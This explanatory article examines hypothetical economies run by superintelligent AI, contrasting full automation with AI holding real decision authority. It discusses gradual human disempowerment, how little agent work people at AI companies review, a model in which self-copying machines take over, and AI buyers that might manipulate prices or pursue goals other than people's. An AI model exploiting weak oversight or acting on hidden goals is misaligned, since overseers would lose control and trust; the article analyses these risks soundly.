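# Economies run by superintelligent AI systems: what they would require and how they differ from full automation

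## What is an economy run by AI systems?

An economy run by AI systems is a hypothetical economy in which software rather than people decides what firms produce, which projects get money and who receives the output. It goes further than full automation, where machines do all the work but people may still decide what the work is for. Economists, AI researchers and at least one blogger have described versions of it since the 2010s, under names such as the ascended economy, the autonomous economy and the machine-only economy. These names do not all refer to the same thing.

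### The battery company

The clearest illustration is a story about a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander first told it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Book Review* (2016), a post on the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. He told it again there in *Ascended Economy?*, after readers had questioned the idea.

At the start, the company pursues profit, but the profit serves the purposes of everyone connected with it. The inventor believes technology improves human life, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

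Alexander then removes the people one at a time. He notes that replacing the inventor, the workers and the chief executive would be good business in each case, but he only asks the reader to imagine the last two steps.

| Who goes | What comes instead | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | An algorithm that searches for better battery designs | Skilled work, and one person's idea of what the battery is for |
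| Workers | Robots | Work, and the wages that supported families |
| Chief executive | A superintelligent program that runs the business | Work, and a human decision about products, suppliers and staff |
| Shareholders | An investment fund under an algorithm's control | Hardly any work; the human power to dismiss the manager, and the people who enjoyed the profit |
| Car buyer | Trucks that haul raw materials between industrial sites | No work inside the company; the human want that the battery served |

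Only the robots on the production line are automation in the ordinary sense, since the company still makes the same thing for the same buyers. The chief executive is a mixed case, because running a company involves both doing work and making choices, but human shareholders still have a say as long as they can fire the program. Once the shareholders and the car buyer are gone, no human has a say. These last two steps automate almost nothing, so someone who tracked the change by counting jobs would miss them.

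In the final stage, every company is like this one. Banks run by algorithms lend to companies run by algorithms, which sell to other such companies. Mines open, railways spread and output grows, and Alexander calls the result "utterly pointless".

Alexander himself doubted this scenario. He reasoned that people have to fund the first company, so humans ought to remain the "stockholders of last resort" however many funds own other funds, though he questioned whether that was right. He also thought an economy could lose its human customers only by accident, because new companies are created to sell to people or to companies that sell to people. He did not expect this future at all. He thought it more likely that superintelligence would cause some abrupt technological upheaval from inside a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. The story therefore gives no reason to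 think the outcome is probable, but it helps distinguish between doing the work, making the decisions, and being the one the work is for, which usually go together.

### What any economy has to settle

Whoever runs an economy, someone or something has to determine what to make, how much, how, and for whom. Someone also has to invest, giving up resources now for output later, and someone has to bear the loss if that output doesn't come. When the battery company starts out, car buyers' orders largely determine what it makes, the inventor and the chief executive decide how, and the shareholders invest and bear any loss.

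Capital means the machines, buildings, software and other things that people make to produce more things, and by extension the money that pays for them. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, a set of slides for a meeting of economists, Korinek (2018) laid out how standard economics separates capital from people. It treats humans as agents, who consume, supply labour and have preferences, and machines as objects, which absorb investment, supply the services of capital and behave as the technology dictates. In this framework a robot cannot want anything, so spending on robots makes sense only because a person will eventually consume something as a result.

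A firm is an organisation that makes contracts in its own name, buys inputs, directs people and machines to turn those inputs into a product, and sells it. The owner of a thing is whoever has the right to decide what happens to it and to keep what it earns. A firm's owners receive whatever remains after the firm has paid its workers, suppliers and lenders. This may be a large sum or nothing, so losses fall on the owners first. They also choose the firm's managers, usually through a board of directors.

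A price is the amount of money at which a buyer and a seller will trade. Prices also help people coordinate. If lithium becomes more expensive, battery makers look for designs that use less of it and mining companies look for more of it, without anyone ordering them to. But prices don't reflect what people want and can't pay for.

That last point explains much of why today's economy serves people as well as it does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas bring it to the customer, mostly for their own gain. She can pay for it mainly because she can do useful work herself. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year), and payment for labour is about 60%. An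 economy that neglected people altogether would therefore lose its workforce and most of its customers. This dependence on people doesn't guarantee good results, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that markets have also served human trafficking.

In his review, Alexander wrote that the economy needs humans "only as laborers, investors, and consumers", and added that most consumers are already organisations. The second claim is misleading because, although firms buy a great deal from one another, much of it goes into products for households, such as the batteries in family cars. The 70% figure counts final purchases, and by that measure households are still the main customers.

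### Superintelligence, agents and autonomy

Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including management and strategy. Public usage is looser. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, describing it as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", and notes that there is no generally agreed technical threshold for its arrival. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objects that using the new label does not make it accurate. Management and strategy are what matter most for running an economy, because a system that could prove hard theorems but not keep a factory supplied could not replace the battery company's chief executive.

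An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as buying, selling or hiring. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a chapter for a handbook on the economics of AI, considers agents that plan and carry out complex tasks over long periods with little direct human oversight. It cites a five-stage scale from OpenAI, in which the third stage is agents that work for several days on a user's behalf. The fifth is a system that can function as an entire organisation, which is roughly what the battery company's business program would have to be. The chapter also notes that developers train such systems on data instead of writing out their goals, so an agent may be very good at pursuing a goal without anyone being sure what the goal is.

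An autonomous economy is one in which AI systems make the main economic decisions and people can no longer effectively overrule them. Both conditions are necessary. Shareholders who let a program pick their investments, but can switch to another program next month, have delegated a task but still control which program does it. A formal right to overrule the systems would not count if nobody could use it in practice. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) makes a related distinction for individual companies, which may use AI tools without delegating any economically meaningful agency to them. By that test, much business software, however sophisticated, is given no such agency.

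### Where the idea comes from

The word "autonomous" had an earlier and much milder use. In *The second economy* (2011), the economist W. Brian Arthur applied it to what he called the second economy, a network of machines that people may design but are not directly involved in running. When a traveller puts a card into an airport check-in kiosk, for example, computers take three or four seconds to look up the flight, the traveller's history, the security lists and the seat, and begin to adjust the aircraft's weight distribution. For freight passing through Rotterdam, a scanner that reads a radio tag and dispatches the shipment had replaced people with clipboards.

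He also estimated that if digital processes added about 2.4% a year to output, the second economy would by 2025 be as large as the whole physical economy was in 1995. He offered this as a very rough estimate, and it assumes that computers caused nearly all recent productivity growth. It measures how much work software does, not who is in charge.

Six years later, Arthur (2017), in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, explicitly used the term "the autonomous economy", and his web page *The Autonomous Economy* presents both essays under that name. The new element in 2017 was intelligence, because firms could now use algorithms for judgements that employees had once made, such as whether to grant a loan. Arthur thought the economy already produced enough for everyone, since total American household income, shared equally among 116 million households, came to about $73,000 each. He saw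 the problem as access, because people got their share through jobs and jobs were disappearing. He left that problem to politics and guessed that the solution would be something Scandinavian, with capitalists guiding production and governments attending to who gets what. So in Arthur's autonomous economy people still decide "for whom?", and that is the main question left for them to argue about.

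One of his thought experiments sharpens the contrast with Alexander. Suppose automatic processes supplied everything, from food to entertainment, at no cost. There would be no priced output, jobs or wages, so measured GDP would be zero, yet everyone would have what they needed. The last stage of the battery story is the reverse, with GDP climbing while the economy serves nobody. An observer could not tell from the amount of automation or the growth figures whether an economy was meeting people's needs.

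Alexander described the "ascended economy" in 2016, between Arthur's two essays. He drew partly on the writer Nick Land, whom he credits hesitantly because he was unsure he had understood him. He was also arguing with Hanson, whose book imagines computer copies of human minds doing most of the work. Alexander feared that competition would leave those copies with nothing but work. Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, that Alexander seemed unable to see moral value in people who were absorbed in their work. That is a fair objection to the word "pointless", at least where the workers have human minds. It is weaker for an economy of algorithms that may have no experiences at all, and it doesn't settle who would make the decisions.

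In his 2018 slides, the economist Korinek asked whether a functioning economy needs humans, and presented a model in which a "machine-only" economy is feasible. The model gets this result by dropping the distinction between agents and objects and treating both humans and machines as things that use up resources and supply work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he told the Darden School of Business, where he taught, "but the basic economic function is the same." The result doesn't show that such an economy is likely, and it depends on how the model describes machines.

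In 2025, researchers turned from whether such an economy could exist to how people might slide into one. Kulveit and colleagues called this slide gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence in small steps without any machine revolt, and they cite Alexander for the idea that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) studied a nearer prospect, a layer of AI agents that trade with one another faster than people can directly oversee. They expect it to arise unplanned and to be "permeable", or closely joined to the human economy, and much of their paper is about how to keep it steerable. *The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI agents should hold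 digital wallets and own assets independently of any human operator, as economic peers of humans.

### What exists now, and what is missing

Nobody has built an autonomous economy or shown that any existing AI system could run one. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists credit, insurance pricing and hiring among the economic decisions that algorithms influence, and suggests that AI is becoming an economic institution alongside markets, firms and contracts. But an algorithm that influences a bank's loan decisions is still far from controlling the bank. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which studies the prospect of agents that fund their own operation, describes today's agents as dependent on a human operator for computing power and tools.

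Superintelligence does not exist yet either, though some in the industry think it may be close. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports the boldest recent claim, by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that AI no longer lacks the intelligence to greatly surpass people in every field. He says it still lacks know-how specific to each field, "plumbing" and experimentation. But much of running a business consists of know-how and plumbing, so even if Wang is right, AI may fall furthest short in the work an AI-run economy would need it to do. OpenAI writes of superintelligence as still ahead, and says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would rather never build it than surrender human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI developers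 to agree on limits. These statements are weak evidence of what OpenAI will do, but better evidence that one of the leading developers does not believe it already has a superintelligent system.

For the battery company's last stage to become a real economy, six requirements would have to hold together.

1. Allocation: AI systems would have to decide where materials, computing power and money go across the whole economy, and do it well enough to keep production running.
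2. Ownership: they would need to hold wealth themselves, or to control it so firmly that the human owner's title made no difference.
3. Firm formation: they would have to found, finance, reorganise and close companies. Alexander's example from 2016 was the DAO, an investment fund with no leader, but its members voted on where the money went.
4. Demand: something would have to buy the output once households no longer did, as the haulage trucks do in the story.
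5. A physical base: mines, power stations, factories and repair crews would have to run without depending on people. Arthur's second economy had none of this, and he said himself that it produced nothing tangible.
6. Freedom from human reversal: people would have to be unable to take the decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. It reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases where people have lost their influence and also, for good, any realistic means of restoring it. An economy could meet the other five requirements and still fail this one, and then it would be a very thorough delegation that people could revoke.

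## How does governing an economy differ from doing all its work?

Descriptions of the far future tend to combine full automation with government by AI systems. *The End of History?* (Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar, 2024), a paper on the economics of superintelligence, describes a future in which artificial agents have replaced all human labour and superintelligent AI manages the entire chain of the economy. But the definitions researchers use to model full automation, or to predict when it will arrive, cover only the replacement of labour.

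### Full automation in surveys and growth models

The best-known forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Respondents estimated when two similar-sounding events would happen. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) gives the wording from the 2023 survey. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people can. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

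Both definitions require only that the machines be possible, so full automation could arrive while everyone was still working. "Every task" includes the tasks of managers, so a machine that met the definition could do a chief executive's work, whether or not anyone had made it chief executive. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation would be among the last to become automatable, 49 answers named a management job, compared with 91 for computing and mathematics, the most common category.

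Grace and colleagues also told respondents to ignore any part of a job in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, set a lower bar of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks and left out those "legally or culturally restricted to humans". A machine might weigh evidence better than twelve citizens, but a jury's verdict counts because the law gives jurors the power to reach one. Both surveys therefore excluded the kind of role in which people have the right to decide. This makes sense for a forecast of technical ability, but it means that none of the resulting dates is a forecast of when AI systems will take charge.

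| Survey round | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The newest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on an AI Impacts survey of 1,580 people. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, so they predate nearly two years of rapid progress. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

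The gap between the columns is strange, since an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. It also appeared in the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put the date for occupations 122 years ahead. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. One of their guesses is that respondents thought the occupations question was about adoption, despite the instruction. That is plausible, because professional readers make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for example, describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the two questions using data from an earlier round, and gives a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

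AI Impacts asked about loss of power in a separate question. In the 2024 round, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the average was 18.3%. Because the question combines two very different outcomes, the answers don't show how likely respondents thought an AI-run economy was.

Economists define full automation with a number. In a task-based growth model, production consists of a range of tasks, machines can do a share β of them, and people do the rest. In a simple version, where every task carries equal weight, output Y depends on the stock of machines K and the amount of human labour L:

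Y = A [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here A is productivity, and ρ is negative when one task is a poor substitute for another. While β is below one, the human tasks limit output to a maximum that depends on the supply of labour, however many machines are added. When β reaches one, the labour term disappears and the equation becomes Y = AK, so doubling the number of machines doubles output, however many people there are.

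Suppose that each dollar's worth of machines produces 30 cents of output a year and that 5% of machines wear out annually. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, the stock of machines grows at a yearly rate of 0.3s − 0.05. Reinvesting 20% gives growth of 1% a year, and reinvesting 60% gives 13%. Automation is complete in both cases, and the growth rates differ only because of a decision about how much to consume now. β doesn't specify who makes that decision. In textbook models, economists assume that a household does. Hadfield and Koh observe that economists have so far mostly treated AI as a tool in production, so this assumption goes unnoticed.

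### The steps of a decision

A well-known account of corporate governance has the vocabulary that these definitions lack. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why organisations survive when the people who run them bear little of the loss from running them badly, as in a company with thousands of shareholders. They divided a decision into four steps:

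- Initiation: someone proposes a use of resources.
- Ratification: someone chooses which proposals go ahead.
- Implementation: someone carries out the chosen proposal.
- Monitoring: someone measures how it went, and rewards or punishes the people responsible.

They found that such organisations give decision control, which consists of ratifying and monitoring decisions, to different people from those who propose decisions and carry them out. At the battery company, an engineer might propose a new factory and a site manager might build it. The board approves the plan beforehand, and a year later it reviews the costs and decides whether to keep or dismiss the chief executive.

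A company could hand initiation and implementation entirely to machines and still have human governance, but its board must keep ratification and monitoring. For example, the board can approve a factory that software designs and robots build. Machines can also do much of the work involved in ratification and monitoring, such as reading a 300-page plan or comparing costs with the budget. The board still makes the decision as long as it could have said no and had some basis for doing so.

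The scheme makes initiation look more harmless than it is. A board can only approve what somebody puts in front of it, and if every plan comes from one AI system, the option people would have liked best may never appear. Partly for this reason, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides the roles differently. It separates doing the work, reviewing it and deciding, and counts setting the direction of research as part of deciding. To govern, then, people must at least be able to send a proposal back and get a really different one, as well as approve or reject it.

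### Formal and real authority

A board can also keep all its formal powers and decide almost nothing. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the recognised right to decide, from real authority, which is actual control over decisions. In the paper's model, real authority passes to whoever has the relevant information.

The model has a principal, here the board, with the right to choose among projects that look alike from the outside, and an agent, here the manager. Both can put effort into learning what the projects are worth. The board succeeds with probability E, and the manager with probability e. If the board succeeds, it picks its own favourite. If only the manager succeeds, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, the manager recommends a favourite and the board approves it. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead.

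The board can rationally approve a plan it does not understand. Suppose there are five plans, of which one would earn the company $10 million, three would earn nothing and one would lose $100 million. Picking one at random loses $18 million on average, and doing nothing earns zero. If the manager's favourite is the best plan for the board seven times in ten, and earns nothing otherwise, approving it earns $7 million on average. The board would approve it without being deceived, because it has no better option.

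This result depends on the board having enough trust in the manager. In this example, the board should refuse if the chance that the recommended plan is the ruinous one exceeds 7%. At 10%, approval loses $3 million on average. AI agents might not warrant that trust. Hadfield and Koh compare the developer of an agent to an employer who cannot write a complete contract, since nobody can specify in advance every goal the agent should have. A board that accepted this argument would reject many proposals. Those rejections would be a real use of power, but only the power to block plans, because an uninformed board still would not know which plan to choose instead.

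In the original model, a board that investigates everything also discourages the manager, who sees less point in looking for good projects if the board is likely to overrule the recommendation. The board therefore has a reason to investigate less. That reason is weaker with AI agents, since developers can in principle design an agent's rewards so that it does not shirk. But directors' time is still limited, and this becomes more of a problem the faster the agent works.

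### Twenty decisions in ten thousand

Suppose a company's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, such as what to pay for lithium and which order to fill first. The board has formal legal authority over all of them but only has time to look into 20. It lets the other 9,980 through because it knows nothing about them, so the AI system has real authority over 99.8% of the decisions.

The percentage can understate the board's oversight because it counts all decisions equally. If the 20 it looked into are investments of $50 million each and the rest are purchases of $1,000 each, the board has looked into about 99% of the money. Chief executives of large companies already work in roughly this way. There are many purchase orders they never see, yet nobody concludes from this that the purchasing department runs the company.

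If the AI system picks the 20 decisions that the board reviews, it could easily hide bad ones. The board could instead draw the 20 at random. If 1% of all decisions are bad in a way that a director would recognise, a random 20 will include at least one of them on 18% of days, and the board will almost certainly find one within a month. Random checks are nearly useless against a single disastrous decision, because the chance of catching it is 0.2%. A sensible board would review every decision above a certain size and sample the rest.

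People can also govern the 9,980 decisions without looking at them, by setting rules. A board that caps how much the company can borrow limits thousands of decisions with one. Its real authority then depends on whether it understands the rule's effects and would hear of a breach. Rules have gaps, and a system much better at strategy than the people who wrote them would find more of the gaps. But "the AI decided it" is misleading when people had already narrowed the choice to a few acceptable options.

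People at AI companies look at a far smaller share of their AI agents' work than the board's 0.2%. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and staff review around 50. Pistillo and colleagues infer that people see about 0.0001% of the agents' activity or less, and that people at OpenAI review between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding runs. These estimates are based on partial company disclosures and concern safety checks, not business decisions. They also find that people at these companies still set the general direction of research and make the go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. So people can control the biggest decisions while inspecting very little of the work, though it is harder to establish how well informed those decisions are.

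### Four combinations

Work and decisions can each lie with people or with machines, which gives four cases.

| | People hold the decisions | AI systems hold the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **People do the work** | A family bakery, where the owner sets the menu and the prices and the staff bake | German petrol stations with pricing software, where an algorithm sets the pump price and people drive the tankers |
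| **Machines do the work** | Programming at Anthropic in 2026, where AI writes most of the code and people decide on releases | No real case; in one economic model, machines produce more machines and people end up with nothing |

Only the bakery fits its cell completely. Germany's petrol retailers began using algorithmic pricing in 2017, and Hadfield and Koh cite this as real-world evidence that separate algorithms can settle on prices above the competitive level. The algorithms had real authority only over prices, and they had no formal authority because the retailers kept the right to switch the software off. The few shops and cafés that companies have put under AI managers belong in the same cell. These cases show that software can take over decisions while people continue to do the physical work, so AI systems could begin to govern parts of an economy before it was fully automated.

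Anthropic is the best current example of machines working under human decisions. As of November 2026, its AI model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase, according to Pistillo and colleagues. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that some research staff at leading AI companies now delegate all their coding. It also notes that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Programming is also far from all the work in a company, let alone in an economy.

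The only examples for the last cell are theoretical. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves too readily, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others. In every stable outcome of the model, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. It is a bit of a stretch to say that AI systems govern this economy, since nothing in the model resembles a board or a plan. People lose their say because of how the machines multiply.

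### Would competition replace the deciders too?

Someone could accept this distinction and still think it hardly matters, because full automation under human governance could not last. Firms replace workers when machines do the job better or more cheaply, and a firm that refuses loses business to firms that don't. Deciding is also a job. It takes time and costs salaries, and people do it badly. Once AI systems decide better than directors do, a firm that leaves its directors in charge will lose business too.

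Pistillo and colleagues explain why the pressure should grow as automation proceeds. A process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so as machines speed up some stages, the remaining human stages account for more of the delay. Suppose a product development cycle takes ten hours, with nine hours of routine work and one hour in which a person judges the result. Removing the person would save 10% of the time. If machines then do the routine work ten times faster, the whole cycle takes 1.9 hours, and removing the person would save 53%.

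Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This fits the argument but is weaker evidence than it seems, because idle time matters little if one person is supervising many sessions, and some sessions may be waiting for a missing detail rather than a decision.

This objection contains two claims that need separate answers. The logical claim would be that full automation and AI governance are the same condition, or that one contains the other, and it is false. Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar describe scenarios, taken from the physicist Max Tegmark, in which people live alongside a superintelligence. In one, it rules as a benevolent dictator, and people are safe but have no control. In another, which Tegmark calls the "enslaved god", people control it and may misuse it. Both scenarios involve the same sort of machine, but it governs only in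 the first. The objection doesn't depend on the logical claim anyway, since anyone who argues that one arrangement will turn into the other already accepts that they differ.

The claim that having AI do all of an economy's work tends to lead to AI governing it may well be partly right, but the strength of that tendency depends on the kind of decision. A board that spends one week of every quarter on major investments slows the company by at most 8%, which rivals would find hard to exploit. The board would account for half the delay only if the rest of the quarter's work shrank to about a week. Competition should therefore remove people first from frequent, small approvals and last from rare, large ones, which is the pattern at AI companies now.

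Owners also have less reason to give up control than to dismiss workers. An owner who replaces workers with machines keeps the wages, but one who stops monitoring the system that runs the business keeps receiving the profit only if the system continues to serve the owner. Fama argued in *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980) that competition between firms forces them to develop efficient devices for monitoring performance. If so, competition should preserve monitoring, but not necessarily by people, since his reasoning would favour an AI system that monitored more cheaply. His argument also starts by dropping the presumption that a corporation has owners in any meaningful sense.

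There is little evidence on how fast decisions are passing to AI. Pistillo and colleagues write that high-level decisions are increasingly passing to AI agents, and they emphasize Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. But "leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the output. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the agents are mostly doing implementation, while people still do the ratification and monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues also report that companies have delegated deciding less than any other part of the work. Better evidence for their view comes from one recent Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction.

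Pistillo and colleagues say that leading AI companies expect AI agents to be developing their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. AI research is unusually well suited to automation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that the companies have unmatched data on how they do it. A railway or a hospital has fewer of these advantages, so even complete delegation inside AI companies would be weak evidence that other organisations could do the same.

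If the causal claim does come true, it may do so without anyone removing the people in charge. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the board could keep its formal authority while E, the chance that it knows what it is deciding, falls as the volume of proposals rises. According to Pistillo and colleagues, human reviewers at AI companies already have to choose between approving work they have not properly checked and passing the checking to more AI agents. To measure this, they propose mixing deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the people in charge reject. American airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell how much real authority those reviewers still have.

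## How would a group of superintelligent systems decide where resources go?

If AI systems ran many firms and the boards approved whatever the systems recommended, the systems would soon compete for the same electricity, metal and land. They could divide these resources by trading, by following a common plan, or by binding themselves to act as a single system.

Suppose a power station generates 8 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 8 million megawatt-hours, of electricity a year, about as much as one large nuclear reactor. Three AI systems could use the electricity: one runs data centres, one runs an aluminium smelter and one supplies households. Together they could use 12 TWh a year, but some uses are worth more than others.

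| What the AI system runs | Best use (value per megawatt-hour) | Next use (value per megawatt-hour) | What it buys at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 3 TWh at $120 | 2 TWh at $60 | 4 TWh |
| Aluminium smelter | 2 TWh at $70 | 2 TWh at $40 | 2 TWh |
| Household supply | 2 TWh at $200 | 1 TWh at $50 | 2 TWh |

### Trade at prices

When the station's owner sells to the highest bidders, the price settles at $60 per megawatt-hour. At $61, 1 TWh would go unsold, and at $59 the systems would try to buy 9 TWh, more than the station can supply. The electricity goes to uses worth $960 million in total, the most that any division of it could achieve.

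The economist Friedrich Hayek stressed in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that buyers need to know very little for this to work. When the price of tin rises, buyers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. In the same way, if a fault cuts the station's output to 6 TWh, the price rises to $70, and the data centres and the smelter each give up 1 TWh, even if neither system knows about the fault.

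A price also makes exaggeration expensive. If the data-centre system bid as though its second block were worth $150, it would get all 5 TWh but raise the price to $70. Its gain (what the electricity is worth to it minus what it pays) would fall from $180 million to $130 million.

The system would do better by understating its needs. If it asked for only 3 TWh, it would lower the price to $50 or less and raise its gain to at least $210 million, but the last terawatt-hour would go to a less valuable use. The textbook case for markets assumes that buyers are too small for this to work. A group of superintelligent systems might well consist of a few very large buyers, which would probably notice that they could lower prices this way.

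### AI buyers that misjudge people

The household system buys electricity on behalf of people, and Hadfield and Koh point out that such a proxy may misjudge what they want. Even if prices don't change, the household gets the wrong things, just as if it had chosen badly itself. The mistakes can also add up and move prices, which no longer reflect how much people want one thing compared with another. A smelter might then shut down to free up electricity for air conditioning that nobody wants.

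For prices to stay accurate, each buyer must be too small to affect the price much, and buyers' mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. Suppose a million households each have an AI buyer that typically misjudges the household's needs by 20%, some too high and some too low. If the mistakes are independent, the average error is around 0.02% and the price barely moves, although many households still get the wrong amount. But if all the buyers run on one model that overestimates every household's needs by 10%, total household demand is 10% too high, and adding more households doesn't reduce the error.

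Both conditions look fragile. A single system that buys for every household, like the one in the table, breaks the first. The second is at risk because only a few companies develop the most capable models, so buyers that appear separate may make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh also mention AI buyers that favour certain marketplaces, and outsiders who manipulate their choices.

The mistakes don't always leave people worse off. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which errors by AI buyers lower market prices enough to benefit consumers overall. The earlier version of their chapter also cites a less encouraging result from Liang, who models AI stand-ins that look for a good match on people's behalf. When enough different qualities matter, people in that model do better by meeting two others in person than by letting imperfect stand-ins search an unlimited number.

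Superintelligent systems would presumably be better at guessing what people want. They wouldn't necessarily buy what serves people, since even a system that predicted people perfectly might have learned to pursue some other goal.

### A common plan

The three systems could instead report what they know to a single planner, which would assign the electricity directly. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether this can work for a whole economy, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises the opening argument, by Ludwig von Mises. He argued that without private ownership of factories and machines, there is no real market to set their prices, so a planner cannot allocate them efficiently.

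In the 1930s, Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error. For the power station, a planning board might announce a price of $45, learn that the systems want 10 TWh, and raise the price. At $65 the systems want only 7 TWh, so the board lowers the price and eventually reaches $60.

Hayek and another economist, Lionel Robbins, had argued that a real economy would involve thousands of simultaneous equations or more, which nobody could solve in practice. Nearly thirty years after his first reply, Lange wrote that he would now answer "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve them in less than a second. He thought of the market itself as a slow, old-fashioned computer that was prone to booms and slumps. But he conceded that some economic problems might be too large for any computer, and that planners would still need to check their forecasts of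 consumer demand against actual sales.

Lange also thought markets were bad at guiding big investments, because current prices reflect current conditions and a big investment changes those conditions. His example was television, where the industry created the demand for sets. Similarly, the case for a second power station depends on what electricity will be worth once the station is running. Lange wanted planners to calculate future "shadow prices" for such decisions. A shadow price is the amount that one more unit of a resource would add to whatever the planners want to maximise.

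AI has revived the argument over central planning. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) reports that Martin Sandbu, a Financial Times columnist, has asked whether AI undermines the strongest objection to planning, that no planner could gather enough information. The blogger DBx (2026) gives AI no more chance of replacing markets than an abacus. The disagreement is easier to assess if we separate three things a planner might lack: computing power, knowledge and honest reports.

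### What superintelligence would change

Computing power is the easiest of these to supply. Hayek accepted that one mind with all the relevant facts could solve the problem in principle, but he added that even this mind wouldn't rework the whole plan after every small change. It would give each resource a number for its importance and compare those numbers to adjust quantities. A superintelligent planner would probably do the same, so something like the $60 would still exist as an internal figure, whether or not anyone paid it.

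But AI would also make the planner's task harder. If the systems that run the smelter and the data centres are as capable as the planner, the planner has to predict the behaviour of systems as complicated as itself. A computer that could easily have planned the economy of 1967 might therefore be unable to plan an economy full of such computers.

Hayek's main objection in 1945 was that much of the knowledge that matters in an economy is local and temporary, a problem faster computers don't solve. A shipper knows which steamer is sailing half empty this week, but a planner loses that fact by lumping all the steamers together in statistics. Hayek therefore thought the person on the spot had to make the decision, using prices to learn whatever else they needed to know. Lange's later essay answers the objection about equations but not this one.

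Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens the objection about knowledge in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that can travel, and it lets a central office process far more of that data. Their model has N local managers and a headquarters that can handle K of their sites. The number λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort. The number α, between zero and one, is the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could still get by working alone. It favours local ownership, because managers put in more effort when they have something of their own to fall back on. If all the managers are alike, central ownership produces more whenever

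λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 sites and α at 0.5, coordination must multiply returns by about 7.6 to meet this condition if headquarters can handle only 20 sites, but by only about 1.5 if AI lets it handle all 100. Central ownership may also win below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. These results assume that local knowledge can be transferred. When it can't, the model favours local ownership, the arrangement Hayek supported.

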